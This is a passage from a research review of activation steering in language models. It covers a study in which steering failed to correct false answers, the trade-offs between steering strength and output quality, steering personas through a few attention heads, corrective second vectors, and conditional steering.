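In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues tested whether steering for truth, rather than tone, can correct false answers. They asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict from the activations which answers would be wrong. They then computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it at one layer, just before the model began its answer.

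They tried six strengths on each model, three in each direction. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Steering at the final layer or sampling the answers randomly didn't help either.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may only correlate with errors, for instance by tracking a confident style, or the intervention may have been too simple. They steered at one layer and one token position, and they note that steering more positions, other layers or individual attention heads might work. They also tested only short factual questions and no model above 7 billion parameters.

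The null result needs replication. The probes' detection scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the direction was not strong to begin with. A correction rate of exactly zero is also surprising, because random sampling alone should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. It may indicate a fault in the steering or scoring code. The paper also gives two different figures, 0.157 and 0.101, for the gap between the probe and a simpler detector on the same model.

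A fixed vector is likely to do poorly on these 500 questions because it adds the same shift for each one. It can help only when the model already has the right answer but something makes it give a different one.

Methods that raise truthfulness scores mostly do so on easier tasks of this kind. REFLEX improved a model's choice among three verdicts. On TruthfulQA, a model can often score well by rejecting a popular myth, which a general push towards doubt could encourage. Inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads, also raised Gemma's accuracy on first answers in the study of caving. Izawa's group could suppress invention in a model told to make things up, but this removes a behaviour without supplying missing facts. These gains are therefore consistent with the null result and don't show that steering can teach a model new facts.

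### Ways to limit the damage

#### Lower strength, with a prompt

The simplest remedy is to steer less. When Braun's team steered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model toward positive sentiment in news summaries, a strength of 1 raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt alone raised it to 0.27. A strength of 2 raised it to 0.79 but was near the range where quality began to decline.

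Braun and colleagues found that combining steering with a prompt gave stronger control at lower strengths, and that moderate strengths best balanced control and quality. Sprejer's results are partly consistent with this. Adding a prompt to steering raised the educational Llama-8B's accuracy from 24.7% to 50.9%, still well below the 66.1% it reached without steering. Sprejer's team tried only the tool's default strength, so a lower setting might have done better.

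#### Fewer heads or layers

Izawa's group looked for where a persona first appears in each model. In both models, three attention heads in a single layer contributed most to all six personas. Switching off the main persona heads in Qwen sharply weakened the persona but left MMLU scores and coherence stable.

The team then compared steering only those three heads with steering the residual stream. They measured the average persona score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. When steering Qwen toward humor, the three heads reached 60.7 and the usual residual-stream method reached 17.8. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

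The exceptions were attempts to make Llama more evil, flattering or prone to hallucination. Steering the residual stream also sometimes lowered MMLU scores less when amplifying harmful personas. The coherence rating covers both clear writing and freedom from hallucination, so it can't show how much of the benefit was factual.

In Yang's comparison, the learned vector with a gate had a larger effect and did less damage when added at all layers than when added at one. Training can spread a small change across the model, so the choice of layers depends on how the vector was made.

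#### A second vector

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo the side effects of steering with another vector. If steering had made an answer less formal, for example, they added a formality vector. This restored the original rating in 78% of cases and preserved the model's steered choice in about 93%. Removing an unwanted feature worked more often (83%) than bringing back a lost one (74%).

The success rate is somewhat generous, because the team tried progressively stronger steering on each answer and stopped at the first strength that worked. They also chose only answers in which a feature had gone from absent to strong or the reverse. In a manual check of 484 successful corrections, 74% had no obvious defects and 16% contained repetition. The team didn't try to restore evidence or remove contradictions, the two features most relevant to accuracy.

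#### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering adds the vector only if the current activation is similar enough to a chosen reference. Siu and colleagues include this option in their benchmark to reduce side effects on unrelated inputs. It can protect accuracy on requests that don't need a new tone, but not when the user wants both the tone and correct facts.

Varying the strength within an answer addresses that case more directly. StyliTruth does this for each token, and its truthfulness suffered badly without it.

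### What applies to vectors built from two versions

The steering studies in this section took their vectors from contrasting texts, sparse autoencoders or direct training, and none used a model-difference vector. There is less direct evidence on vectors built from two versions of a model. It consists of REFLEX's explanation ratings and the degenerate output that Cao and colleagues saw at high steering strengths.

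The warning about strength probably applies to model-difference vectors too, since any large enough addition can push activations outside their normal range. The overlap between style and truth may differ in size, because these vectors also contain whatever else the training changed. In Yang's comparison, LoRA fine-tuning itself lowered the relevance of replies by 0.30 points. Steering with a vector computed from such a model could reproduce part of that loss, even at a modest strength.

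Researchers could adapt Izawa's approach fairly easily by subtracting the base and fine-tuned models' activations separately in each attention head. To test the result, they could fine-tune a model on texts rewritten in a new tone with every claim and hedge unchanged, build the steering vector, and sort the steered answers into Balani and Panda's categories of changed claims and changed tone. If false claims still appeared at low steering strength, errors in the training texts could not be the cause.
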